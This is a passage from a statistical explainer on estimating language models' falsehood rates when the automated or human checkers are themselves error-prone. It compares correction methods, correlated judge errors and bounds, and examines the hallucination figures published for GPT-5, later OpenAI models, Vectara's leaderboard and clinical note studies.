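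Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the apparent rate and subtracts the checker's average error:

θ = p − d

To calculate d, the evaluator takes a random sample of claims with reference labels, counts the false positives, subtracts the number of missed falsehoods and divides by the sample size. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate s and f separately. The result is unbiased even if the checker is poor, as long as the reference labels are correct and the sample is random.

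An estimate corrected for the checker's errors can still be less precise than one that ignores the checker. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 claims contains 5 falsehoods on average, but the checker makes about 11 errors, 10 of them false positives. Estimating how often the checker errs therefore involves more random variation than counting the falsehoods directly. Even if the checker labels an unlimited number of other claims, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the 1,000 reference labels alone.

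A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the checker less weight:

θ = r + λ(p − pᵣ)

In this formula, r is the share of the reference sample that is false and pᵣ is the share that the checker flags. If the sample happens to contain more flagged claims than usual, it probably also contains more falsehoods, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the checker, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned version.

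If the checker labels n claims and m others have reference labels, the best value is

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)(s − f)/(p(1 − p))

With unlimited machine labels, λ is the probability that a flagged claim is false minus the probability that an unflagged claim is false, which is 0.29 in the example. The untuned version improves on the reference labels alone only if this difference is more than 0.5. For this checker, that requires an actual falsehood rate above about 1.2 percent.

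The table compares the methods for the example's model. The first four rows assume unlimited machine labels, and the last assumes 10,000.

| Method | Reference labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,000, random | 0.41 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 1,000, random | 0.33 |
| Reference labels alone | 1,000, random | 0.22 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1,000, random | 0.20 |
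| All flags and a sample of unflagged claims | 1,140 | 0.12 |

Tuning makes the method safe to use, but at this falsehood rate the checker adds very little to a random reference sample. Only about 14 of the sample's 1,000 claims are flagged, so most of the labels go to claims that are almost certainly true. Choosing which claims to recheck helps far more than improving the formula. The tuning is also approximate in practice, because the evaluator must estimate λ from a sample with only about four correctly flagged falsehoods.

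### When each correction is valid

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a paper for ICML 2026, Chen and colleagues compare prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They prove that in large samples, even the untuned version of prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. When there are two possible labels, the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to the most precise method available for this design.

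They then simulated datasets of 2,000 items with true rates from 10 to 90 percent. The judges were 60 to 80 percent accurate, and between 1 and 10 percent of the items had human labels. The intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate at least about as often as intended. The tuned intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than the untuned ones. With the least accurate judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

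The researchers found the same order with real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes, and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration sample. Out of a possible 100 percentage points, the 90 percent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

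None of these tests involved a rate near 1 percent, although the variance formulas give the same order in the 10,000-claim example. All the tests used a calibration sample drawn at random from the data being evaluated.

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction for cases where developers collect human labels in advance and reuse them while the material under test keeps changing, which they argue happens often. Double sampling then gives wrong estimates because the probability that a flagged claim is false depends on how common falsehoods are.

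Suppose an evaluator calibrates the example's checker on an older model with a true falsehood rate of 2 percent. About 62 percent of the checker's flags are correct for the older model, compared with 29 percent for the new one. Applying the older model's figures to the new model gives an estimated falsehood rate of 1.3 percent with double sampling or tuned prediction-powered inference, and 0.8 percent with the untuned version. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 0.5 percent if the checker's s and f are the same for both models.

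The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on where the reference labels come from. If they come from a random sample of the audited model's own claims, prediction-powered inference is more precise and doesn't require assuming that s and f carry over from elsewhere. If they come from another model or an older test, Rogan–Gladen is better as long as the checker's error rates are likely to be the same. Neither method is reliable when both the falsehood rate and the difficulty of the claims have changed. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

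Someone auditing a particular model can usually draw a random sample of its claims, so the case for Rogan–Gladen is fairly weak there. The case is stronger for a developer who monitors a model daily and cannot afford new human labels every day.

### Whether adjudicators stay independent

All these methods treat the second label as correct. An adjudicator who can see the first label may go along with it, as some second annotators did in the pilot by Huang and colleagues. In the first round of their main study, the specialists changed 4 of 23 correct labels, or 17 percent, to match the machine's mistaken verdicts.

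If adjudicators deferred equally often to the 100 wrong flags in the 10,000-claim example, they would confirm about 17 of them, and the rate from flagged claims alone would be 0.57 percent instead of 0.4. This is only an illustration, because most of the claims in that study contained planted errors. Seeing the first label could also lower the estimate, because an adjudicator who knows that the checker passed a claim may read it less carefully and miss the rare falsehood in the unflagged sample.

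Adjudicators who receive only flagged claims can guess the label even when it is hidden. Mixing flagged and unflagged claims in random order prevents this. But adjudicators who work without the checker's findings may miss evidence that the checker found. One compromise is to have them record a verdict before reading the checker's evidence, then record any change. The evaluator can then see how often adjudicators corrected a verdict after reading the evidence and, for claims with known answers, how often they switched to a wrong one.

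An adjudicator can make the same mistakes as the checker even without seeing the checker's labels. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes studies that used DNA-based methods to settle disagreements between a new DNA-based test and conventional methods. The researchers did not consider the DNA-based retests independent of the new test and expected them to favour it. The retests generally did when only the new test was positive, but when only the conventional methods were positive, the retests more often supported those, so the shared technology did not decide every case. A language model that rechecks a similar model's verdicts could likewise repeat its mistakes, especially if both rely on the same search results.

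Even fully independent adjudicators need to be much more accurate than the original checker. If they wrongly mark one in every 1,000 true claims as false, the unflagged sample will contain about one such mistake. Scaling the sample up to all the unflagged claims turns that mistake into an extra 0.1 percentage points in the estimate, as much as the missed falsehoods add. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of true claims as false, the estimate rises to about 1.5 percent, slightly worse than the checker's original 1.4 percent.

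Reviewing the few unflagged claims that an adjudicator marks as false takes a panel little work and removes most of these mistakes. But this review is also one-sided, so it cannot find a falsehood that both the checker and the adjudicator passed.

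## Estimating the rate when no label can be trusted as correct

Every correction so far relies on reference labels that are close to correct. If even the best adjudicators mislabel about as many claims as the model gets wrong, an evaluator has no such labels. Evaluators usually then give each claim to several fallible checkers and estimate the rate of false claims from the overlap between their verdicts.

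### Majority voting

Suppose three checkers label the 10,000 claims in the running example. Each catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones, and a claim counts as false if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly flags a true claim with probability

3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 0.03 percent

and catches a false one with probability

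3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 90 percent

The majority of the three checkers flags about 48 claims as false, and 45 of them are. This gives an apparent rate of 0.48 percent, close to the true 0.5 percent, whereas a single checker's labels give 1.4 percent. Using three checkers seems to produce an accurate estimate without any reference labels.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on the checkers making their errors independently. Suppose all three wrongly flag the same 0.3 percent of true claims, perhaps because the first search result is out of date. They err independently on the other true claims, and each checker's overall false-positive rate is still 1 percent. The majority's false-positive rate is then about 0.31 percent, ten times as high as before. The majority flags about 76 claims, 31 of them true, and the apparent rate is 0.76 percent.

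Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is as accurate as before. Adding similar checkers would not help, since they would flag the same 30 misleading claims. In the worst case, exactly two checkers flag each wrongly flagged claim, and the majority's false-positive rate is 1.5 percent, higher than a single checker's.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives figures for a panel of three models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, that labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not. Experts determined the correct labels. Each model wrongly flagged 13 to 15 percent of the non-toxic texts. If their errors had been independent, all three together would have flagged about 0.3 percent of these texts, but they flagged 4.3 percent. A majority of the models wrongly flagged 10.6 percent, which is twice what independence predicts and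 only modestly better than a single model. These models are old and had high error rates, but few other studies show directly how often false positives coincide.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

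### Latent class models

A more sophisticated method estimates each checker's error rates and the falsehood rate together, using only the pattern of verdicts. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because every claim belongs to one of two classes, true or false, that nobody observes. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known version for multiple labellers in 1979. For three independent checkers in the example, it works as follows:

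1. Guess the correct verdicts, for instance by majority vote. This marks 48 claims as false.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the falsehood rate and each checker's error rates. Each checker seems to catch about 85 percent of falsehoods.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false. It is now 84 percent for a claim with two flags and 1 percent for a claim with one.
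4. Recalculate the rates, weighting each claim by its probability, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

If the verdict patterns occur exactly as often as expected, the procedure settles on the correct values: a falsehood rate of 0.5 percent, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

This is possible because three checkers provide enough observations to determine all the unknowns. For example, the share of claims that all three flag is

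θs₁s₂s₃ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃

Multiplying the rates in this way requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a claim is true, knowing one checker's verdict doesn't help predict another's. With k checkers there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of verdicts. Their shares add up to 1, which leaves 2ᵏ − 1 separate observations. There are 2k + 1 unknowns, which are the falsehood rate and two error rates for each checker.

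| Design | Unknowns | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 3 | 1 |
| Two checkers | 5 | 3 |
| Two checkers, two sets of claims | 6 | 6 |
| Three checkers | 7 | 7 |
| Four checkers | 9 | 15 |

An evaluator needs at least as many observations as unknowns, but that is not always enough. For example, the model fits the data equally well with "true" and "false" swapped throughout, so the evaluator also has to assume that the checkers are better than chance.

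S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter proposed the design with two sets in 1980, for medical tests used in two populations. An evaluator could apply it to claims from an older model with a falsehood rate of 2 percent and a newer one with a rate of 0.5 percent. If each checker has the same error rates on both sets, the second set adds three observations but only one unknown, its falsehood rate. If the two falsehood rates were equal, the second set would add no information and the unknowns could not be determined.

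The two sets therefore have to differ in how often their claims are false but not in how hard those claims are to judge, which can be difficult to arrange. On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had an s − f of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's.

Shared errors also bias estimates from latent class models. If 0.3 percent of true claims fool all three checkers, the three-checker model estimates a falsehood rate of 0.77 percent, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent. It counts those true claims as falsehoods that all three checkers caught. These wrong values reproduce the observed patterns exactly, so no test of the model's fit could detect the error. The design with two sets does even worse in this case. With two such checkers, it would estimate the new model's falsehood rate at 0.97 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

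With a fourth checker, there are six more observed proportions than unknowns, which can sometimes reveal that the checkers' errors are not independent. But the verdicts alone cannot show whether a claim that every checker flags is an obvious falsehood or a true claim that misleads them all.

Some newer methods drop the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges, which adds many unknowns. If every pair of checkers can have its own tendency to err together, separately for true and false claims, three checkers involve 13 unknowns and provide only 7 observations. It takes five checkers for the observations to match the unknowns, at 31 each. Even then, the evaluator has to assume that the links between pairs account for every error that three or more checkers share.

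Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried the Dawid–Skene method on verdicts from nine language models. On four datasets, the method's accuracy ranged from 1.3 percentage points below a simple majority vote's to 0.8 points above.

### Whether checkers err independently

One requirement of conditional independence is that all true claims be about equally easy to misjudge, and likewise all false ones. Moderate differences in difficulty do little harm. The checker described earlier wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of true claims about well-known subjects and 3 percent of those about obscure ones. Two such checkers would both flag the same 0.02 percent of all true claims in the same four-to-one mix, compared with 0.01 percent if difficulty were constant. A small set of claims that almost every checker misjudges does far more harm.

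Kohli's results suggest that such cores exist. The nine models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Differences in difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on any of the three datasets of this kind. However, Kohli chose many items because people disagree on them and took the annotators' majority verdict as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

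The second requirement is that the checkers use separate evidence. Giving each checker different sources helps only if those sources are based on independent research, because even different search engines can return copies of the same mistake.

Checkers also need to make different mistakes, but language models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed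 on wrong answers more often than other models did, and so did more accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The researchers compared models of similar ability from different developers, using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often.

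Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

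Correlations like these are often expressed as an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The three models tested by Hossain and colleagues were worth 1.4. As they point out, the effective number describes the noise in the average vote and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

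Counting every vote as a separate observation also makes error bars too narrow. In one set of simulated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, 28 percent showed a significant difference only because the test treated ten judges' votes on the same item as independent.

A given correlation between checkers' errors has a larger proportional effect when errors are rare. If two checkers each wrongly flag 1 percent of true claims, the share that both flag is f² + ρf(1 − f). This is 0.01 percent when ρ is 0 and 0.56 percent, or 56 times as much, when ρ is 0.56. The earlier example, in which 0.3 percent of true claims misled all three checkers, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3.

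But the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues observed may be too high, because wrong reference labels can make independent judges look correlated. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose judges are independent and 97 percent accurate, but 5 percent of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would seem to be about 92 percent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59, close to the observed figure. The label audits described earlier found label error rates of about 5 percent and higher.

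Hossain and colleagues tested for this problem by flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran the test on ten weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. For the same reason, bad labels cannot explain most of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found among weak models. The correlation between the best current models' errors is much less certain.

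### Variety in the panel

Asking the same model several times adds little. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the answers, and the nine judges were still equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found less similarity when they mixed levels of ability. The errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of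 the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3 percent).

People are probably more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But people lose some of that independence if they all read the same machine-written explanation before labelling.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave crowd workers claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers also saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which reached the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. When the explanation was wrong, these workers judged 35 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 49 percent for workers with no help and 54 percent for those who read passages from Wikipedia. Today's models are wrong less often,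 but their mistakes may be at least as persuasive.

### Checkers that resemble the audited model

Checkers can also make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often stronger for models from the same company. The grading model also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. A checker that relies on its own knowledge will therefore tend to flag true claims by a more accurate model as false.

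Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

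Shared blind spots of this kind make the estimated falsehood rate too low. If all three checkers in the example believed 20 of the model's 50 falsehoods, their verdicts on those claims would look like verdicts on true ones. A latent class model would then estimate a rate of about 0.3 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Shared errors can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

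### Bounds on the true rate

The alternative is to drop the independence assumption and work out which falsehood rates are compatible with the data. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari helped develop it for data with errors.

If nothing is known about the checkers' accuracy, their verdicts are consistent with any rate of false claims from 0 to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues show that this holds for any number of claims and checkers, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that false claims are flagged at least as often as true ones doesn't narrow the range, since both could still be flagged equally often.

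Knowing the checker's minimum sensitivity is enough to set an upper limit on the true rate. The apparent rate is p = sθ + f(1 − θ), and neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed p. This means that f is at most p/(1 − θ), which is about p when falsehoods are rare, and θ is at most p/s. If the checker catches between 50 and 100 percent of falsehoods, the true rate is between 0 and 2p. It is 0 if every flag is wrong, and 2p if every flag is right and the checker missed half of the falsehoods. For the example's apparent rate of 1.4 percent, the range is 0 to 2.8 percent.

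Several checkers can narrow this range even if their errors are related. Suppose each of the three catches at least 80 percent of falsehoods, so that false claims have at least 2.4 flags on average. To find the highest possible number of falsehoods, the evaluator sorts the claims by number of flags and counts down from the top until the claims counted average 2.4 flags. When 0.3 percent of true claims mislead all three checkers, about 55 claims have three flags, 21 have two and 211 have one. The count includes all the claims with two or three flags and about 18 with one, so at most 94 claims, or 0.94 percent, can be false.

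The table shows the possible falsehood rates in this case, ignoring sampling error.

| What is known about each checker | Range from one checker | Range from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Sensitivity at least 50% | 0–2.8% | 0–2.6% |
| Sensitivity at least 80% | 0–1.7% | 0–0.9% |
| Sensitivity at least 80%, false-positive rate at most 1% | 0.4–1.7% | 0.4–0.9% |

All of these ranges contain the true rate of 0.5 percent and, though wide, are still useful for some decisions. If a certifier required a rate below 1 percent, three checkers with a sensitivity of at least 80 percent could show that this model passes, but one could not. Neither one checker nor three could show that the model meets a limit of 0.1 percent.

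More checkers do not always narrow the range, however. In the toxicity data, GPT-4's labels and error rates alone gave a range of 49.7 to 70.7 percent for the share of toxic texts, and adding the other two models' labels did not narrow it. Keeping only the number of flags per text, without recording which model raised them, widened the range to 34.8 to 73.1 percent. Evaluators should therefore store each checker's verdict separately.

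### What would narrow the range

The upper limit on the true rate depends on the checker's minimum sensitivity, and even a minimum of 50 percent can be optimistic. If sensitivity is about 25 percent, like GPT-Researcher's, the true rate could be as high as 4p. Planting known falsehoods among the claims is a fairly easy way to establish a minimum. If a checker catches 80 of 100 planted falsehoods, its sensitivity is at least 72 percent, with 95 percent confidence, provided the planted falsehoods are no easier to catch than the model's own.

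Raising the lower limit above zero takes more work, because the evaluator has to show that the false-positive rate is below the apparent rate. For a single checker in the example, the false-positive rate is 1 percent and the apparent rate is 1.4 percent. With about 1,700 claims known to be true, the evaluator would have only an even chance of showing this difference at the same level of confidence.

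Rechecking only the claims that most checkers flagged is much cheaper. At least two of the three checkers flag about 76 claims, which would cost around $570 to recheck at $7.50 each. If the adjudicators confirm 45 of them as false, the falsehood rate is at least 0.45 percent. The upper limit also falls, because the 31 claims they clear no longer count as possible falsehoods. If each checker is known to catch at least 70 percent of falsehoods, the true rate is between 0.45 and 0.64 percent.

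The adjudicators' labels don't have to be perfect for this. If they wrongly confirmed one in twenty of the 31 true claims, the lower limit would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

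## What published low falsehood rates can support

Developers rarely publish their checker's sensitivity s or false-positive rate f alongside a low falsehood rate p. The bounds from the previous section still apply, so the true rate is between zero and p/s, and f is at most about p.

### GPT-5 on public prompts

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made very few false claims when it could search the web. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 percent on three public sets of prompts. Two, both called LongFact, contain machine-written questions about broad concepts or about specific people and places. The third asks for biographies of notable people.

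The checker was o3, an older OpenAI model, which listed the claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agreed with o3's verdicts on these prompts. If o3 caught at least half of the falsehoods, the true rate for the biographies is between 0 and 2 percent. If it caught only a quarter, as GPT-Researcher did with research reports, the upper limit is 4 percent.

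Other models' scores help a little in estimating the false-positive rate. On the LongFact questions about concepts, o3 flagged 0.6 percent of the claims made by a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Sampling error aside, o3 cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 0.6 percent of that model's true claims. That would be a very low false-positive rate by the standards of the studies described earlier. But o3 flagged only 0.7 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims on the same questions, so most of those flags could still be mistakes.

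o3 also marked each claim as true, false or unsure. At these rates, the treatment of "unsure" matters a lot. If 1 percent of the claims were unsure, counting them as false would roughly double the reported rate.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 is better supported. o3's rates on the three sets were 4.5, 5.1 and 5.7 percent. If the checker has the same sensitivity for both models and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, o3's true rate on the first set would be 20 times gpt-5-thinking's, although its apparent rate is only about six times as high.

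gpt-5-thinking's falsehoods may be harder for o3 to detect than o3's own. Even if o3 detected them only half as often, gpt-5-thinking's falsehood rate would still be about a third of o3's on the first set, leaving false positives aside. Only a much larger difference in sensitivity would erase the improvement. o3 was also grading its own answers in this comparison, which might lead it to flag fewer of them, but it still flagged about one in twenty of its own claims.

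A low rate on these prompts is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use. Without web access, the older GPT-4o had rates of 0.9 and 1.1 percent on the two LongFact sets, slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's 1.1 and 1.4 percent, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. But on real ChatGPT conversations, where both models could search the web, OpenAI measured 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 4.5 percent for gpt-5-thinking.

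### GPT-5 on real conversations

The 4.5 percent comes from prompts representative of ChatGPT's production traffic. An automatic grader with web access counted every claim that contained a minor or major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
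| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

This is the only GPT-5 test for which OpenAI reports a human check of the grader's factual verdicts, the 75 percent agreement mentioned earlier.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If the grader and the people had each flagged 5 percent of the claims, they could have disagreed on at most 10 percent. For them to disagree on 25 percent, the shares they flagged must add up to at least 25 percent. OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more errors than people did. If that means it also flagged more claims, it must have flagged at least 12.5 percent. In the table, only o3 and GPT-4o have rates that high, and even for them, the grader and the people would have had to flag almost entirely different claims.

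The most likely explanation is that the validation sample contained far more errors than normal ChatGPT output. Another possibility is that agreement was measured across more than two verdicts, so that calling an error minor instead of major counted as a disagreement. OpenAI does not report the sample's size or the mix of claims in it.

The mix matters because very different graders could reach 75 percent agreement. The table shows the sensitivity that would produce that agreement and the true falsehood rate that the measured 4.5 percent would then imply. It assumes that the people were right, that the grader never flagged a true claim, and that its sensitivity was the same on the production traffic.

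| False claims in the validation sample | Grader's sensitivity | True rate for gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 70% | 64% | 7% |

These figures are upper limits. If the grader flagged some true claims as false, the actual rate is lower, and it could be close to zero if f is close to 4.5 percent.

The people may have been wrong too. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader had usually found a real error. Many of the grader's apparent false positives were therefore probably errors that people had missed. But the FDA warns about this kind of one-sided recheck, and if people miss many errors, they and the grader may have accepted quite a few of the same falsehoods.

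Grading errors again affect the comparison with o3 less than the rate itself. The measured rate for gpt-5-thinking is 65 percent lower than o3's, and if the grader wrongly flagged 2 percent of each model's true claims, the real reduction would be about 77 percent.

Measuring the share of responses with any error requires a considerably more accurate grader than measuring the share of false claims. A response from gpt-5-thinking contains about 7.5 claims on average. If a grader has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, it will find at least one error in about 7 percent of error-free responses. The 4.8 percent in the table counts only major errors, so the grader must have wrongly reported major errors much less often than that.

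### System cards since August 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards (the technical reports published with its models) are even less useful for estimating how often its models state falsehoods in ordinary use. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update, covers three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts to be difficult and that the results do not reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT. The text gives only relative improvements, such as roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant.

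In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reduced the hallucination section to one test, on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The October card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the one for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, list only this test. OpenAI describes no human check of the grader in the hallucination sections of the August card or the Astra card.

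Flagged conversations are a sensible place to look for errors, but testing on them favours newer models. If two models are equally accurate but fail on different prompts, a test built from the older model's failures will make the newer one look more accurate. One of the two measures in the Astra card is whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Some users will have flagged true statements, and unless someone verified the flags, a model that repeats one of those statements would be penalised for being right.

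OpenAI publishes some absolute rates in its launch announcements. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figure for Astra changed twice within about a day, from 4.2 percent in the first version of the post to 2 percent a few hours later, and then back to 4.2 percent. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

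If the noise is a few percentage points, a rate of 2 or 4 percent means little on its own. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by a similar 2.8, even though one rate was about three times the other. A grader that stopped wrongly flagging 2 or 3 percent of true claims would produce roughly this pattern. A change in the prompts or the models' settings might also produce it, and the published numbers are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

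Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card gives barely any detail about this test, not even the number of items. That number would greatly help readers judge whether the drop from 4.2 to 2 percent was due to chance. A drop of that size is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce with 500 independent items in each run, but with 5,000, chance would be a very poor explanation.

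A model's settings can matter more than any of this. On OpenAI's internal benchmark, GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7 percent at low reasoning effort and 4.3 percent at maximum effort, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra*. Astra's published scores are the highest it achieved at any effort level, according to its announcement, so users should expect more errors at other settings.

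OpenAI also reports unflattering results. On 29 October 2026, it gave free ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6 Luna that writes shorter answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that this version had higher factual error rates than its 7 October predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than the August model.

Shorter answers can raise the share of false claims without adding any falsehoods, because the model leaves out easy true statements. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase here. The August card measured the share of false claims and the share of responses with an error on three sets of prompts. If the six measures here are the same ones, the share of responses with an error also rose, and shorter answers would normally lower it. OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart, but the increase is fairly convincing if OpenAI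 used the same grader for both versions.

Anthropic also tests its models for invented facts. A third-party summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Like OpenAI's relative improvements, this result ranks the models without giving a falsehood rate.

### Vectara's summaries

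Vectara's own classifier labels the summaries on the company's summarisation leaderboard. Since all the evidence is in one document, the classifier cannot make a mistake by failing to find the right web page, but a summary can pass by faithfully repeating an error in the document.

The leaderboard no longer shows very low rates, at least for the four leading developers mentioned earlier, whose latest releases had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent.

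These two numbers allow a rough check of the classifier. Its false-positive rate on the best model's summaries cannot be more than 6.5 percent. If it caught at least half of the unfaithful summaries, that model's true rate of unfaithful summaries is between 0 and 13 percent. If the classifier has the same error rates on the worst model's summaries, at most 6.5 of the 19.2 points are false positives, and that model's true rate is between about 14 and 38 percent.

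The ranges for the two models do not overlap, and under this assumption the gap between their true rates is at least as large as the measured gap of 12.7 points. A buyer could reasonably use the leaderboard to choose between them. Choosing between two models a point apart would be much riskier, because a small difference in style could change how often the classifier wrongly flags a faithful summary. For example, it might wrongly flag a model that paraphrases heavily more often than one that copies phrases from the document.

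### Clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors annotated 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written from consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences, or about 191.

The margin of sampling error is only a few tenths of a percentage point, even allowing for some clustering of errors within notes. The uncertainty comes mainly from the doctors' own mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the accurate sentences, about a third of the 191 flags would be mistakes, and if they wrongly flagged 1 percent, two-thirds would be.

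The doctors could also have missed hallucinations. The specialists tested by Huang and colleagues caught between 53 and 73 percent of planted errors when they worked alone. If the doctors caught 53 percent of hallucinations and flagged no correct sentences, the true rate would be 2.8 percent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because checking a note against a consultation should be easier than checking a research report against the scientific literature. But readers can easily stop paying attention when 98 or 99 sentences in a hundred are fine.

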